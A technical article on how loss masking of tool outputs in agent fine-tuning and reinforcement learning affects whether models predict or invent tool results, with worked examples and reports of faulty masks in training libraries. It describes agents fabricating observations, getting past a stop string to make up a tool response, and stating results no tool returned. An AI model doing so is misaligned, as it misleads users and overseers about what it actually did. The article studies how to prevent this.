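# Training choices that determine whether agents learn to predict tool outputs

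## Agent transcripts and the tokens a model is trained on

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, given the tokens before it. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. A language model becomes an agent when a program connects it to tools such as a search engine, a database or a computer's command line. The model writes a request in an agreed format, the program runs the request and inserts the output into the text, and the model continues writing from there.

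Developers train agents on transcripts of agent runs, which mix the model's own text with text from its tools. They can train on all of this text or only the model's part, and most now do the latter. The choice affects how well a model can predict what a tool will return. It may also affect how often a model invents a tool result and presents it as real, but that is a separate question.

An observation, or tool output, is the text that a tool or environment returns and that the program inserts into the model's context. A transcript is the full record of a run, with the task, the model's turns and the observations in order. Many papers call it a trajectory or a rollout.

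### A short transcript

Suppose a user asks a shop's agent for the price of a lamp. In the token counts below, each word, number, punctuation mark and function name is one token. Real systems split text more finely and add markers around each turn.

| Segment | Text | Where it comes from | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | What does lamp 4417 cost? | inserted (the user's question) | 6 |
| Reasoning | I should look up the price. | written by the model | 7 |
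| Tool call | lookup_price(4417) | written by the model | 4 |
| Turn end | a token that hands over to the tool | written by the model | 1 |
| Observation | price: 38.50 euros | inserted by the environment | 4 |
| Answer | Lamp 4417 costs 38.50 euros. | written by the model | 6 |
| Turn end | a token that ends the reply | written by the model | 1 |

The model ends its turn by writing a turn-end token, which signals the program to run the tool call. This token is part of the model's text, although users never see it.

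Observations in real transcripts are often much longer than four tokens. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained on 50,000 command-line transcripts in *Don't Mask the Environment*, and observations made up about 45% of the 710 million tokens.

### Next-token training and the loss mask

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example text. For agents, the examples are finished transcripts, usually from a stronger model. In *AgentTuning*, for example, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 attempt tasks in six environments, including web shopping and database queries, and kept 1,866 successful or largely successful runs as examples for smaller models.

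At each position, the model receives the real text up to that point and assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss for that token is the negative logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

A loss mask is a list of zeros and ones, one per token, that determines which tokens enter the average. If $y_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $m_i$ its entry in the mask, the loss is

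$$L = -\frac{\sum_i m_i \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\sum_i m_i}$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before position $i$. Under the usual convention, the mask for the lamp transcript looks like this:

```
task          000000
reasoning     1111111
tool call     1111
turn end      1
observation   0000
answer        111111
turn end      1
```

Nineteen of the 29 tokens count. The task and the observation do not.

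The model can still see tokens that have a zero in the mask. The condition $y_{<i}$ in the formula is not masked, so the model has the whole observation in its context when it predicts the answer. The figure 38.50, for example, appears in both the observation and the answer. Its mask value is zero in the observation, so failing to predict it there adds nothing to the loss, but it is one in the answer, where the model can most easily predict the figure by copying it from the observation a few tokens earlier. Masked training therefore still teaches a model to read and use tool output. Gradients from the answer tokens even pass back through the internal states that the model computed while reading the observation. Masking removes only the direct training signal for predicting the observation itself.

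A developer who wants that reward can change the four zeros to ones, which adds an observation loss, a training term that rewards the model for assigning high probability to the real observation tokens. Zhang and colleagues give this term an adjustable weight $\lambda$. Each token in the model's turns has weight 1, each observation token has weight $\lambda$, and the divisor is the sum of the weights, which would be $19 + 4\lambda$ for the lamp transcript. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary masked training, and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives observation tokens the same weight as the model's own. The user's task stays masked either way. The change needs no new data and almost no extra computation, since the model already processes the observations as context.

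### The mask in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the model produces the transcripts itself and training depends on how well each run turned out. Many agent developers use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which scores each run against other runs on the same task. Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, used it to train a model that answers questions by querying databases. For each question they sampled 16 complete runs and gave each a reward $R_i$, mostly for whether its final query returned the right rows. They then computed an advantage for each run:

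$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If four of the 16 runs find the right price for the lamp and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful run then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each failed run about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the successful runs more probable and those of the failed runs less probable, within limits on how far one update may go. When all 16 runs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

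Here too, Kakkar and colleagues set the mask to zero for every observation token, but keep the tokens in the context so that later turns can draw on them. Without the mask, they argue, training would reward the model for memorizing the contents of particular databases and corrupt the update with tokens the model never chose. Under the GRPO formula, leaving the mask out would also make real tool output from failed runs less probable, even though the tool had worked correctly. Adding an observation loss, by contrast, makes the real output more probable whether the run succeeds or fails.

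The mask on observations matters most in SFT and GRPO. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, is the other method researchers have used to discourage models from inventing tool results.

### Predicting an observation and making one up

A model can learn to predict an observation from the real transcript up to that point. Researchers measure this with teacher-forced prediction, in which they feed the model a real text and record the probability it gives to each token, without letting it generate any text. After the call in the lamp transcript, a well-trained model might give high probabilities to "price" and "euros" and a low one to 38.50, which it cannot infer. Zhang and colleagues scored their models this way on 300 transcripts held back from training.

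A model can also learn to write an observation instead of stopping. This shows up only in free generation, where the model writes its own continuation, as it does in use. After lookup_price(4417), the model should produce the turn-end token. If it instead continues with "price: 41.00 euros", the invented line appears where the tool's reply belongs, and the model may then treat it as fact. Whether this happens depends on the probability of the turn-end token after the call and on whether the surrounding program stops generation there. A model could predict tool output very well and still stop every time.

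Finally, a model can assert in its answer a result that no tool returned. Suppose the lookup fails with an error message and the model replies that the lamp costs 41 euros. The model stopped when it should have and wrote nothing in the tool's place. All the invented text is in the answer, where the mask is one under either convention, so this behaviour depends most directly on which answers the training examples contain or the reward favours. Both this unsupported claim and an invented tool reply are fabricated observations, meaning tool results that the model wrote or asserted although no tool returned them.

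A run can have this last problem and still reach a correct answer. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a paper that popularized agents alternating between reasoning and tool calls, inspected by hand 50 runs in which a prompted model had used Wikipedia to answer a question correctly. In 6% of them, the reasoning or the facts were hallucinated. *ReAct* also selected its fine-tuning examples by whether the final answer was correct, which does not exclude such runs.

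Benchmark scores have the same limitation. *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on question-answering transcripts and then made its search tool return "None" half the time. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 39.2% to 33.6%, compared with a fall from 31.4% to 20.8% for the same model with prompting alone. Fine-tuning made the model more robust to failed searches, but the scores don't show whether it reached a correct answer by searching again or by answering from memory.

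### How masking became the convention

The earliest work on fine-tuning agents seems not to have masked observations. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Google's PaLM model, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, on 3,000 transcripts. They describe the training target as "all thoughts, actions, observations", given the question, and their training details mention no mask, so the models also learned to write the sentences retrieved from Wikipedia.

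Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, also appear to have trained on returned text, though they used a different method. They had a model insert tool calls into ordinary web text, ran the calls, and kept only those whose results made the following words clearly easier to predict. In one example, a sentence about 400 out of 1,400 participants has a calculator call and its result, 0.29, just before "29%". They then fine-tuned the model on the expanded text with "a standard language modeling objective", which on the ordinary reading includes predicting the 0.29. In use, however, the model never wrote the results itself. When it produced the arrow symbol that comes before a result, the program interrupted it, called the tool and inserted the response.

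Masking tool outputs from the loss probably began with chat formats. Zeng and colleagues recorded each agent run as a conversation between a user and a model, with the environment's outputs in the user's turns. They took the format from Vicuna, an open chatbot, so that they could mix agent transcripts with ordinary conversations, and they computed the loss only on the model's output. They don't explain why they masked the rest. Chat training masks the user's messages because a chatbot doesn't need to write them, and tool outputs were masked too because they were in the user's turns.

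Chen and colleagues, writing in the same month, did treat masking as an open question in FireAct. In an appendix, they compared fine-tuning with and without a mask on observations and found no consistent effect on accuracy. Their main models were probably unmasked, because the headline scores for the two Llama-2 models, 26.2 and 34.4, are identical to the unmasked scores in the appendix. The appendix table labels its rows as CodeLlama, a sister model, but its caption says Llama-2, and the matching scores suggest the caption is right. Zhang and colleagues cite FireAct among the papers that exclude observations from the loss, which does not fit this evidence.

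By 2026 masking was routine. In *GameGo*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 55,060 transcripts of agents building browser games, and counted only the agent's thoughts, responses and tool calls in the loss. They mention this in one sentence of their training details and give no reason. In *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model Agents*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025) train small agents to match the output probabilities of large ones. They label every token as reasoning, action or observation, and drop the observations from the loss because these record the environment's feedback rather than the agent's behaviour, and because a small model might overfit to them. They mention an optional extra loss term on observations, but none of their reported experiments use it.

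These reasons are plausible, and they may look sufficient for an agent that will never have to produce tool output. But they assume that reading the environment's feedback is useful to a model and that learning to predict it is not. Zhang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and add that researchers have rarely tested it.

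## What the training loss should teach, in theory

A more serious argument for masking is that a model trained to predict tool output will start to invent it. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook based on the author's own training runs, Verma (2026) warns that such a model learns to confidently make up plausible results instead of running the tool and reading the reply. A web agent, for example, would invent page contents and confirmation screens. Verma gives this as a rule, without a run comparing training with and without masking. Whether it holds depends largely on the format of the transcripts and on how the surrounding program stops the model's generation.

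### The loss with a weight on tool output

Zhang and colleagues write the loss for one transcript as

$$L_\lambda = -\frac{\sum_{i \in A} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}) + \lambda \sum_{i \in O} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{|A| + \lambda |O|}$$

where $A$ is the set of positions that the model wrote, $O$ is the set of observation positions and $\lambda$ is the weight on observations. Suppose a partly trained model gives each of its own 19 tokens in the lamp transcript a probability of 0.8. Its predictions for the observation are less even:

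| Tokens | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| the model's own 19 tokens | 0.8 each | 4.24 in total |
| price | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| : | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 38.50 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| euros | 0.6 | 0.51 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the loss is 4.24 divided by 19, or 0.22. With $\lambda = 1$, the four observation tokens add 8.22 to the sum, and the loss is 12.46 divided by 23, or 0.54. The price contributes more than half of the 12.46.

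Training with $\lambda = 1$ can quickly improve predictions of the other three observation tokens, because every successful lookup returns the same format. If their probabilities rise to 0.95, 0.99 and 0.9, their combined loss falls from 1.31 to 0.17. The price is harder to predict. The model can learn what lamps usually cost, which might raise the price's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, or it can memorize the price of lamp 4417. Kakkar and colleagues mask observations partly to prevent such memorization. Memorization could also plausibly lead to fabrication, since a model that has memorized an old price can state it without looking it up.

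The observation loss also weakens the training signal from the model's own tokens, each of which now counts for 1/23 of the average instead of 1/19. In Zhang and colleagues' data, where observations make up about 45% of all tokens, the weight of each of the model's own tokens falls by at least 45%.

Masking also has a drawback. With $\lambda = 0$, an observation affects the loss only through the text the model writes after it, and most of that text concerns the next step. *ACC* (2026), a paper on training models to use long contexts, argues that agents therefore learn to use each observation for the next action and never learn to combine evidence from many turns. "Never" is too strong, because the paper's own loss formula includes the final answer, which can depend on any earlier observation, though the answer is only one turn among many.

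### From predicting an observation to writing one

At an observation position, the loss raises the probability of the real output, given the history and the finished call. In a chat format, the model writes a turn-end token after the call, and the program then writes a header, a few tokens that open the tool's turn, before the output. An observation loss makes "price" more probable after that header. It doesn't directly affect what the model writes right after the call, where the target is the turn-end token for any value of $\lambda$.

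A model could still write a false tool reply in this format in two ways. It could skip the turn-end token and continue with the reply inside its own turn, which never happens in a sound training transcript. Or the program could fail to stop generation at the turn-end token, and the model could then write the header and the reply. An observation loss would probably make this second failure worse, especially if the developer has also unmasked the header, because training would then have covered every token of the sequence.

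Zhang and colleagues describe observations as tokens that the deployed agent will never generate. This is a fair description of their program, where each observation arrives as a separate message, but it doesn't show how the model would behave if the program let it continue. Because the same network makes all the predictions, training on observations could also make similar text more probable at nearby positions, including the one right after the call. This is the strongest argument that Verma's warning applies to a chat format, though the formula doesn't show how large the effect is.

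The warning applies more strongly to plain-text transcripts. In the ReAct format, the model's action and the tool's output form one continuous text, and the label "Observation:" follows the action with no turn-end token between them. The table shows what the model learns to write right after a call, assuming the mask covers both the label and the output.

| Format | Target with $\lambda = 0$ | Target with $\lambda = 1$ | What stops the model |
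|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | none | "Observation:", then the output | a stop string |
| Separate turns | turn-end token | turn-end token | the turn-end token |

In plain text with $\lambda = 1$, the loss directly trains the model to write the label and then the tool's output. The usual protection is a stop string, a piece of text that makes the program cut off generation as soon as it appears. Toolformer's program similarly interrupted the model at the arrow symbol.

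A model trained with masking still needs a stop string. With $\lambda = 0$, the model has no training target after the call and falls back on whatever it learned earlier. Training on the label may help, because a stop string works only if the model writes exactly that string and the server checks for it. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents under faulty conditions, lists a bug report in which a model got past the stop string "Observation:" and made up a tool response.

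Models can also skip the observation. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested 13 models with a plain-text format and no stop string. In 469 runs, proprietary models gave a wrong answer without any tool call being executed. In 462 of these, the model wrote an action and a final answer in one response. The program gave priority to the final answer, so the action never ran, and the answer stated the result the model expected. An observation loss would, if anything, discourage this, because the target after an action would always be "Observation:" rather than "Final Answer:".

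Switching Qwen2.5-14B from the plain-text format to its native function-calling format also raised the share of runs in which it issued tool calls from 61% to 93.5%, without any change in training.

### How reliably a model has to stop

Even in a chat format, an agent must produce the turn-end token after every call, and long runs contain many calls. If the model stops correctly with probability $s$ each time, and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one overrun in $n$ calls is

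$$1 - s^n$$

| Probability of stopping | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.9999 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |

After an overrun, the model might add a comment or a second call rather than a fabricated observation, so these figures are upper limits for false tool replies that arise in this way. They also assume that the program samples tokens at exactly the model's probabilities. Many developers lower the temperature, which shifts probability towards the most likely token. At a temperature of 0.6, which Zhang and colleagues used in their evaluations, a stopping probability of 0.99 becomes about 0.9995 if all the remaining probability lies on one other token. The chance of an overrun in 30 calls then falls from 26% to 1.4%. However, calls are not independent, because one invented reply in the context could make the next one more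 likely.

A developer would probably not notice from the training loss whether the turn-end token has a probability of 0.99 or 0.999. The losses on that token are 0.010 and 0.001, respectively, a gap of about 0.0005 when averaged over the 19 tokens of the lamp transcript. To detect the difference, the developer would have to check the token's probability directly or run free generation many times. The turn-end token also needs a one in the mask, which some faulty training software gets wrong.

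### What a mask leaves in place

Language models learn to continue tool output before any agent training, because their pretraining text contains terminal sessions, log files and programming tutorials in which a command precedes its output. A zero in the loss mask doesn't undo this, since it doesn't penalize the model for predicting tool output. Masked training can still change these predictions as a side effect. Zhang and colleagues found that it made their models worse at predicting terminal output than the base model. But a developer who wants to make invented output less likely has to train the model to produce something else in its place, such as the turn-end token, or penalize invented output directly.

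The closest evidence comes from user messages, which chat training usually masks in the same way. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave chat models only the header that opens a user's turn, and the models continued with plausible user questions. They used Meta's Llama-3-Instruct to collect 4 million questions this way, along with the model's answers. They report that the method works even when training masked the loss on user messages, and suggest that the models keep an implicit memory of what such messages look like.

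Xu and colleagues did not test tool turns, but these are closely parallel to user turns. A model trained with masked observations would probably also write convincing tool output if given the header of a tool's turn. If so, the model can write fake output whether or not training masks observations, and whether it does so in use depends on whether the model or the program running it writes the header. A chat program stops at the turn-end token and adds a user header only when there is a real message to insert.

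### Predictions learned from an expert

An observation loss may also teach a model to be overconfident, even when the model always stops. When the transcripts are a stronger model's successful runs, the actions in them often worked because of things the stronger model knew. A weaker model that copies those actions without that knowledge may expect the same success.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal chances. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A model then learns from records that show only which box the expert opened and what was inside. In these records the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize, so the model correctly learns that

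$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{expert opens box 1}) = 1$$

The records give the model no reason to prefer either box, so when it has to choose, it picks one at random and has a one-half chance of a prize. But it still predicts a prize with certainty, because it treats its own choice as evidence about where the prize is. That inference was valid only for the expert's choice, which depended on the prize's location. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

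The remedy in probability theory is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written $do(a)$, which says nothing about the location:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{box 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In agent training, the box could be a file path that the expert had good reason to try. An observation loss on the expert's transcripts would teach the model that such guesses succeed. Masking the observations removes that direct lesson, but the model could still learn to expect success from the expert's next actions, which follow from the guess having worked. In normal use, the real observation corrects this mistake. If the model writes the observation itself, the mistake goes uncorrected, and the model is likely to invent a successful result.

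The effect should be smaller when the context contains most of what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues note that rich observations can identify the task and so limit the delusion. Training on the model's own runs should also help, because the recorded outcomes follow from its own choices. In the box example, such records would contain frogs half the time.

### Answers whose source is missing

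Even with a correct mask, training can teach a model to state values that are missing from its context. Suppose a developer shortens the lamp transcript to fit a length limit and the observation drops out. The answer, "Lamp 4417 costs 38.50 euros", is still there, and all its tokens have a one in the mask. With the observation in context, the model might give 38.50 a probability of 0.98, for a loss of 0.02. Without it, the probability might be 0.001 and the loss 6.9, so training strongly raises the probability of a number that the model can't get from its context. The model can't learn every price from thousands of such examples, but it could learn to state a specific price after a lookup whether or not the context contains one.

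This argument is an inference from how the loss works, and the evidence for it comes from related problems. Many agents now meet the condition because they rewrite their own history. *RECAP* (2026) describes the usual method, called compaction. When the history exceeds a fixed length, the model writes a summary of its progress and key observations, then continues from the summary instead of the full record. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the outcome of the whole run, so it gives only indirect feedback on whether the summary was accurate.

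*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined agents that act on such summaries. The agent can't tell which entries came from the environment and which the summarizer inferred, so it treats both as fact. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry. The paper proposes checking each entry against the original record and deleting the unsupported ones.

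These failures occurred in use, but runs like them could become training examples. If the summary omits the lamp's price and the answer states it, nothing in the context supports that price. If the summary contains a guessed price and the answer repeats it, training teaches the model to repeat guesses from summaries, even though no tool returned them. Filtering for successful runs would remove many wrong guesses but keep the ones that happened to be correct.

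The lamp answer without its observation has a defect that text-generation researchers have studied for years. Their models learn to summarize a document or describe a table, and the example texts often contain facts that are not in the source. According to the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), this mismatch is the main way training data causes hallucination, because it encourages models to write text that the source does not support. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) cites an estimate that 62% of the example texts in one large dataset, built automatically from the internet, include information missing from their tables.

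Research on unfamiliar facts suggests the same thing. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) fine-tuned models to answer questions without any reference text, and varied how many of the examples contained facts the model did not already know. The models learned those examples much more slowly than the others, and their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as they learned them. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also found that models begin to make confident false statements at the same time as they acquire new facts. As with the unseen tool result, the training answer states something the model has no basis for. The analogy is imperfect, since these facts were missing from the model's memory, while the lamp's price is missing from its context.

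Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions tend to mirror the answers attached to unfamiliar examples in its training data. If those answers are "I don't know", the model tends to give the same answer. For the shortened lamp transcript, this suggests replacing the answer with a statement that the result is no longer available, or with a second lookup.

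Evidence on hidden information in training is more mixed. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher that sometimes sees information the student will never have. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, concludes that the hidden information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it sees in use, and harmful if the student has to assume or memorize it. A tool result hidden from the model fails this test unless the model can call the tool again.

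Some developers filter their data accordingly. *GATES* (2026) trains a student without access to a document that its tutor can read, and excludes any tutor text that mentions the document. Kakkar and colleagues gave their teacher model the correct database query for the hardest questions, then removed examples in which the hidden query leaked into the reasoning.

However, the harm does not always appear. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) tracked how often a student mentioned hidden information on TauBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with tools, and found no increase during training. Mentioning hidden information differs from making up a tool result, so the result weakens the analogy more than it weakens the argument about missing sources.

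### Why reinforcement learning is different

In GRPO, an unmasked observation token receives the run's advantage, positive or negative, although the model did not choose it. The standard theory gives no reason to include such tokens. The probability of a whole transcript is a product of two kinds of terms, where $h_t$ is the history before turn $t$, $a_t$ is what the model writes and $o_t$ is the observation:

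$$p(\text{transcript}) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\, P_{\text{env}}(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The model's parameters $\theta$ affect only $\pi_\theta$. They have no influence on $P_{\text{env}}$, the probability that the real tool returns a certain output. When a developer works out how to change $\theta$ to increase the expected reward, the environment's terms therefore drop out:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

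GRPO replaces the reward $R$ with the advantage and limits the size of each update, but the sum should still cover only the model's own tokens. An unmasked observation adds a term for the model's prediction of the tool's output, but changing that prediction does not change what the tool returns. Kakkar and colleagues also leave observations out of the ratio that GRPO uses to compare the current model with the version that produced the run. That ratio corrects for changes in how the model samples tokens, so it should not include observations, which the model did not sample.

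The extra term can also distort what the model expects the tool to return. In the earlier group of 16 runs, four succeed with an advantage of 1.73 each and 12 fail with an advantage of −0.58 each. Suppose that eight of the failed runs looked up the wrong item and received an error message, while the other four received the right price but answered wrongly. The correct price and the error message then appear in eight runs each, with total advantages of 4.6 and −4.6 respectively. Unmasked training would make the price more probable and the error less probable, even though the tool returned both correctly. The model would learn to expect the outputs that accompany success, which is similar to the optimism in the box example but would be caused by the reward.

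A separate observation loss avoids this problem. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, add it to GRPO as its own term:

$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}}(A) + \lambda\, L_{\text{Env}}(O)$$

The advantage applies only to the model's tokens. Observation tokens receive the ordinary next-token loss in every run, so the model has something to learn even when all 16 runs fail and every advantage is zero. The observations come from the model's own runs, which should reduce the false confidence that expert transcripts can teach. Shrivastava and colleagues average the observation loss separately before they multiply it by $\lambda$, so their values of $\lambda$ are not directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues.

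A tool reply that the model wrote itself, unlike a real one, is part of the model's own turn, so its tokens have a one in the mask and receive the run's advantage like any other text the model wrote. If the run fails, training makes the invented reply less probable, a penalty that masked fine-tuning never applies. If the model guesses correctly and the run succeeds, training makes the invented reply more probable.

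## Engineers' reports of faulty loss masks

Verma's handbook warns that agents trained on tool output learn to invent it. Verma built the handbook around failed training runs, but it documents none that failed in this way. Such a run would give the warning weight. Its appendix of experiments lists a search agent and a coding agent, but not the web agent from the warning. The chapters on that agent give a four-week plan for building one and report no measurements.

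The closest entry in Verma's catalogue of failures is "tool-token contamination". When the loss covers tool output, scores on held-out tasks drop after 50 or more training steps and the model starts to repeat text from its context. Verma classes this as observed or measured but, unlike in several other entries, names no run. The symptom also differs from fabrication, because a model that repeats a passage the search tool returned is copying real output.

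Verma adds that the training loss falls smoothly while the model gets worse. This claim is easier to accept, because a model can quickly lower its loss by learning the repeated formats of tool output, even if the text it generates is getting worse. Verma did see a similar gap in a vision-language model that used no tools. The training software had misaligned the image tokens, and the loss looked plausible while the model's output was broken.

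Other engineers' reports are more specific about causes but give no better evidence of effects. In *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model as a shopping agent and listed the bugs from their practice run, including a faulty loss mask. They fixed these bugs before the runs they report, so they did not measure how the faulty mask would have affected the finished agent. Case reports like this one show how a fault arises, but not how common it is or how often it leads to fabrication.

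### Masks that contain only zeros

Training software usually receives a transcript as a list of messages, each labelled with a role such as user, assistant (the model) or tool. A chat template, a short script that comes with the model, turns the list into one text with markers around each turn. To build the loss mask, the software must identify which parts of that text the assistant wrote. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, relies on generation markers in the template that enclose the assistant's output. According to Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, most templates lack these markers.

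Verma describes the result for Qwen3.5, an open model. When a developer set TRL to train only on the assistant's text, some versions of TRL stopped with an error because they found no markers, while others returned a mask of zeros and continued. The Qwen team rejected proposals to add the markers, saying that masking is the training software's job. Bansal and colleagues had the same problem with the earlier Qwen3, whose template gave them no way to compute a mask.

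If all 29 mask values in the lamp transcript are zero, the model gets no gradient from it. The model doesn't learn to call the tool, stop after the call or use the result, but it doesn't learn to fabricate observations either. Any it fabricates would come from its earlier training. Verma writes that the loss curve can still look plausible, though a completely empty mask should give a loss of zero or an undefined value. The curve could look plausible if only some transcripts had empty masks, since the others would still produce an ordinary loss.

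This problem now has a standard fix for Qwen3.5. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* lists it among the models for which TRL 1.7.0 supplies a corrected template. The list for version 1.4.0 did not include it. Developers who use an unsupported model still have to add the markers themselves.

A related fault stalled one of Verma's own reinforcement learning runs. A commonly recommended setting masks every response that reaches the length limit, so that the model doesn't learn from unfinished text. In this run, many good responses reached the limit, and the setting masked most of the batch. Too few responses remained per question for their rewards to differ, so the model stopped learning.

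### Library defaults

TRL includes tool output in the loss unless the developer excludes it. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* gives False as the default for `assistant_only_loss`, and with that value the loss covers all the text in a conversation. A developer who trains on agent transcripts without changing the setting therefore trains on the tool output at full weight, as well as on the user's questions.

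| Software and data format | Does tool output count by default? |
|---|---|
| TRL, whole conversations | yes |
| TRL, prompt and completion | yes, if it is in the completion |
| NeMo AutoModel, agent transcripts | no |

The prompt-and-completion format can be misleading because TRL computes the loss only on the completion by default. If the prompt is the user's question and the completion is the rest of the run, the tool output is part of the completion and counts toward the loss.

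*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends an older TRL component for completion-only training, arguing that training on prompts wastes gradient and can make a model memorize them. The example code specifies the header that opens an assistant turn but no marker for its end. That is enough for one question and one answer, but in an agent transcript the loss could continue into the tool output after the first call. Bansal and colleagues report that the same component's mask went past the end of the assistant's turns in their data, without any error message.

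NVIDIA's library NeMo AutoModel has the opposite default. Its loader for agent transcripts, documented in *nemo_automodel.components.datasets.llm.agent_chat*, leaves user messages and tool output out of the loss. One option restricts the loss to the last assistant turn. In the lamp transcript, the loss would then cover only the seven tokens that make up the answer and its end-of-turn marker, so the model would not be trained to make the tool call or to stop after it.

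Even when the loss mask is correct, a length limit can cut off the assistant text that the model should train on. TRL truncates each example to 1,024 tokens by default and keeps the beginning. The command-line transcripts that Zhang and colleagues used average about 14,200 tokens, so the default would remove more than nine-tenths of a transcript of average length, including the final answer. If the task description and the first tool output are long, little or none of the assistant's text may remain. A Hugging Face forum thread, *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True*, lists truncation among the things that can break assistant-only training, along with missing markers and software that ignores the mask.

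NeMo AutoModel has an option that keeps the answer and drops the oldest exchanges instead. It cuts only where a user message begins, so each tool call stays with its result. However, this can remove the information the answer depends on. Suppose the user first asks for the lamp's price and later asks what two lamps cost. If the loader drops the first exchange, the mask is still correct, but the model trains on "77 euros" with no price in its context, as in the shortened lamp transcript discussed earlier. Of all the data settings in these libraries, this one probably comes closest to directly teaching a model to give unsupported answers.

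### Masks shifted by retokenization

Another fault arises when software converts tokens to text and back. A program has to decode the model's tokens to find out whether they contain a tool call. The simplest way to continue is to add the tool's output to the list of messages and tokenize the whole conversation again, but the same text can correspond to different token sequences. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) explains that a model may write "hello" as two tokens, "he" and "llo", while the tokenizer encodes the word as one. Spaces or the order of arguments in a tool call can also change when the program rewrites the call in a standard format.

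If the software made the mask for the original tokens and applies it to the new ones, every value after the first difference falls in the wrong place. Suppose the model wrote the lamp call as four tokens, and the second tokenization splits it into five:

```
               tokens   mask
task           6        000000
reasoning      7        1111111
tool call      5        11111
turn end       1        0
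observation    4        0001
answer         6        111111
turn end       1        (no value left)
```

The model now trains on "euros" in the tool's output, and the loss no longer includes either turn-end token. Shifts can add up over a long run. Bansal and colleagues found that Qwen3's standard template produced a sequence that differed from their exported transcripts by about twenty tokens, which is more than all the text the model wrote in the lamp example.

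Retokenization harms reinforcement learning even when the mask is correctly placed, because the update applies to tokens the model never chose. Hugging Face says the visible signs are occasional spikes in the loss and, eventually, an error about mismatched lengths. Retokenization doesn't directly reward invented tool output, but it could lead to fabrication if the turn-end token were dropped.

Hugging Face fixes this by keeping the model's original tokens in one growing list and never tokenizing them again. The program records each token's mask value as it adds the token. To get the tokens for a tool result, it applies the chat template to a short dummy conversation with and without the result and takes the difference. This works only if adding a tool result leaves the earlier text unchanged. Hugging Face tested 19 model families, and all but Qwen3 met this condition. Qwen3's template drops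 an empty reasoning block from an assistant turn once another message follows it, and changing one line fixed this.

Agents that summarize their own history need another masking rule, because the summary replaces tokens they wrote earlier in the context. Hugging Face recommends setting the mask to zero for everything up to and including the latest summary and training only on what follows. This keeps the update valid, but the summary gets no training signal, so this training would not teach an agent to stop writing guesses into its summaries.

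### Turn-end tokens left out of the loss

Padding can also cause the turn-end token to be left out of the loss, even when the mask isn't shifted. Software adds filler tokens to shorter transcripts so that all transcripts in a batch have the same length. If a tokenizer has no padding token, TRL uses the end-of-sequence token instead, which in many chat models is also the turn-end token. Software that masks every token matching the padding token then also masks every real turn-end token. Masking padding by its position avoids this problem.

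Verma reports the opposite fault in veRL, a reinforcement learning library. The loss included padding whenever a run ended without an end-of-sequence token. The suggested fix is to exclude every token that matches the padding token, but in a model that uses the same token for padding and end-of-sequence, this would also exclude the real end-of-sequence tokens from the loss.

Markers in the wrong place can have the same effect. The template for Cohere 2 adds the turn-end token after the section that handles the different roles, so markers around the assistant's part alone would miss it. Hugging Face's corrected version moved the token inside the markers. For Google's Gemma, Hugging Face did the opposite and kept the header that opens the model's turn outside the markers, because the program writes that header.

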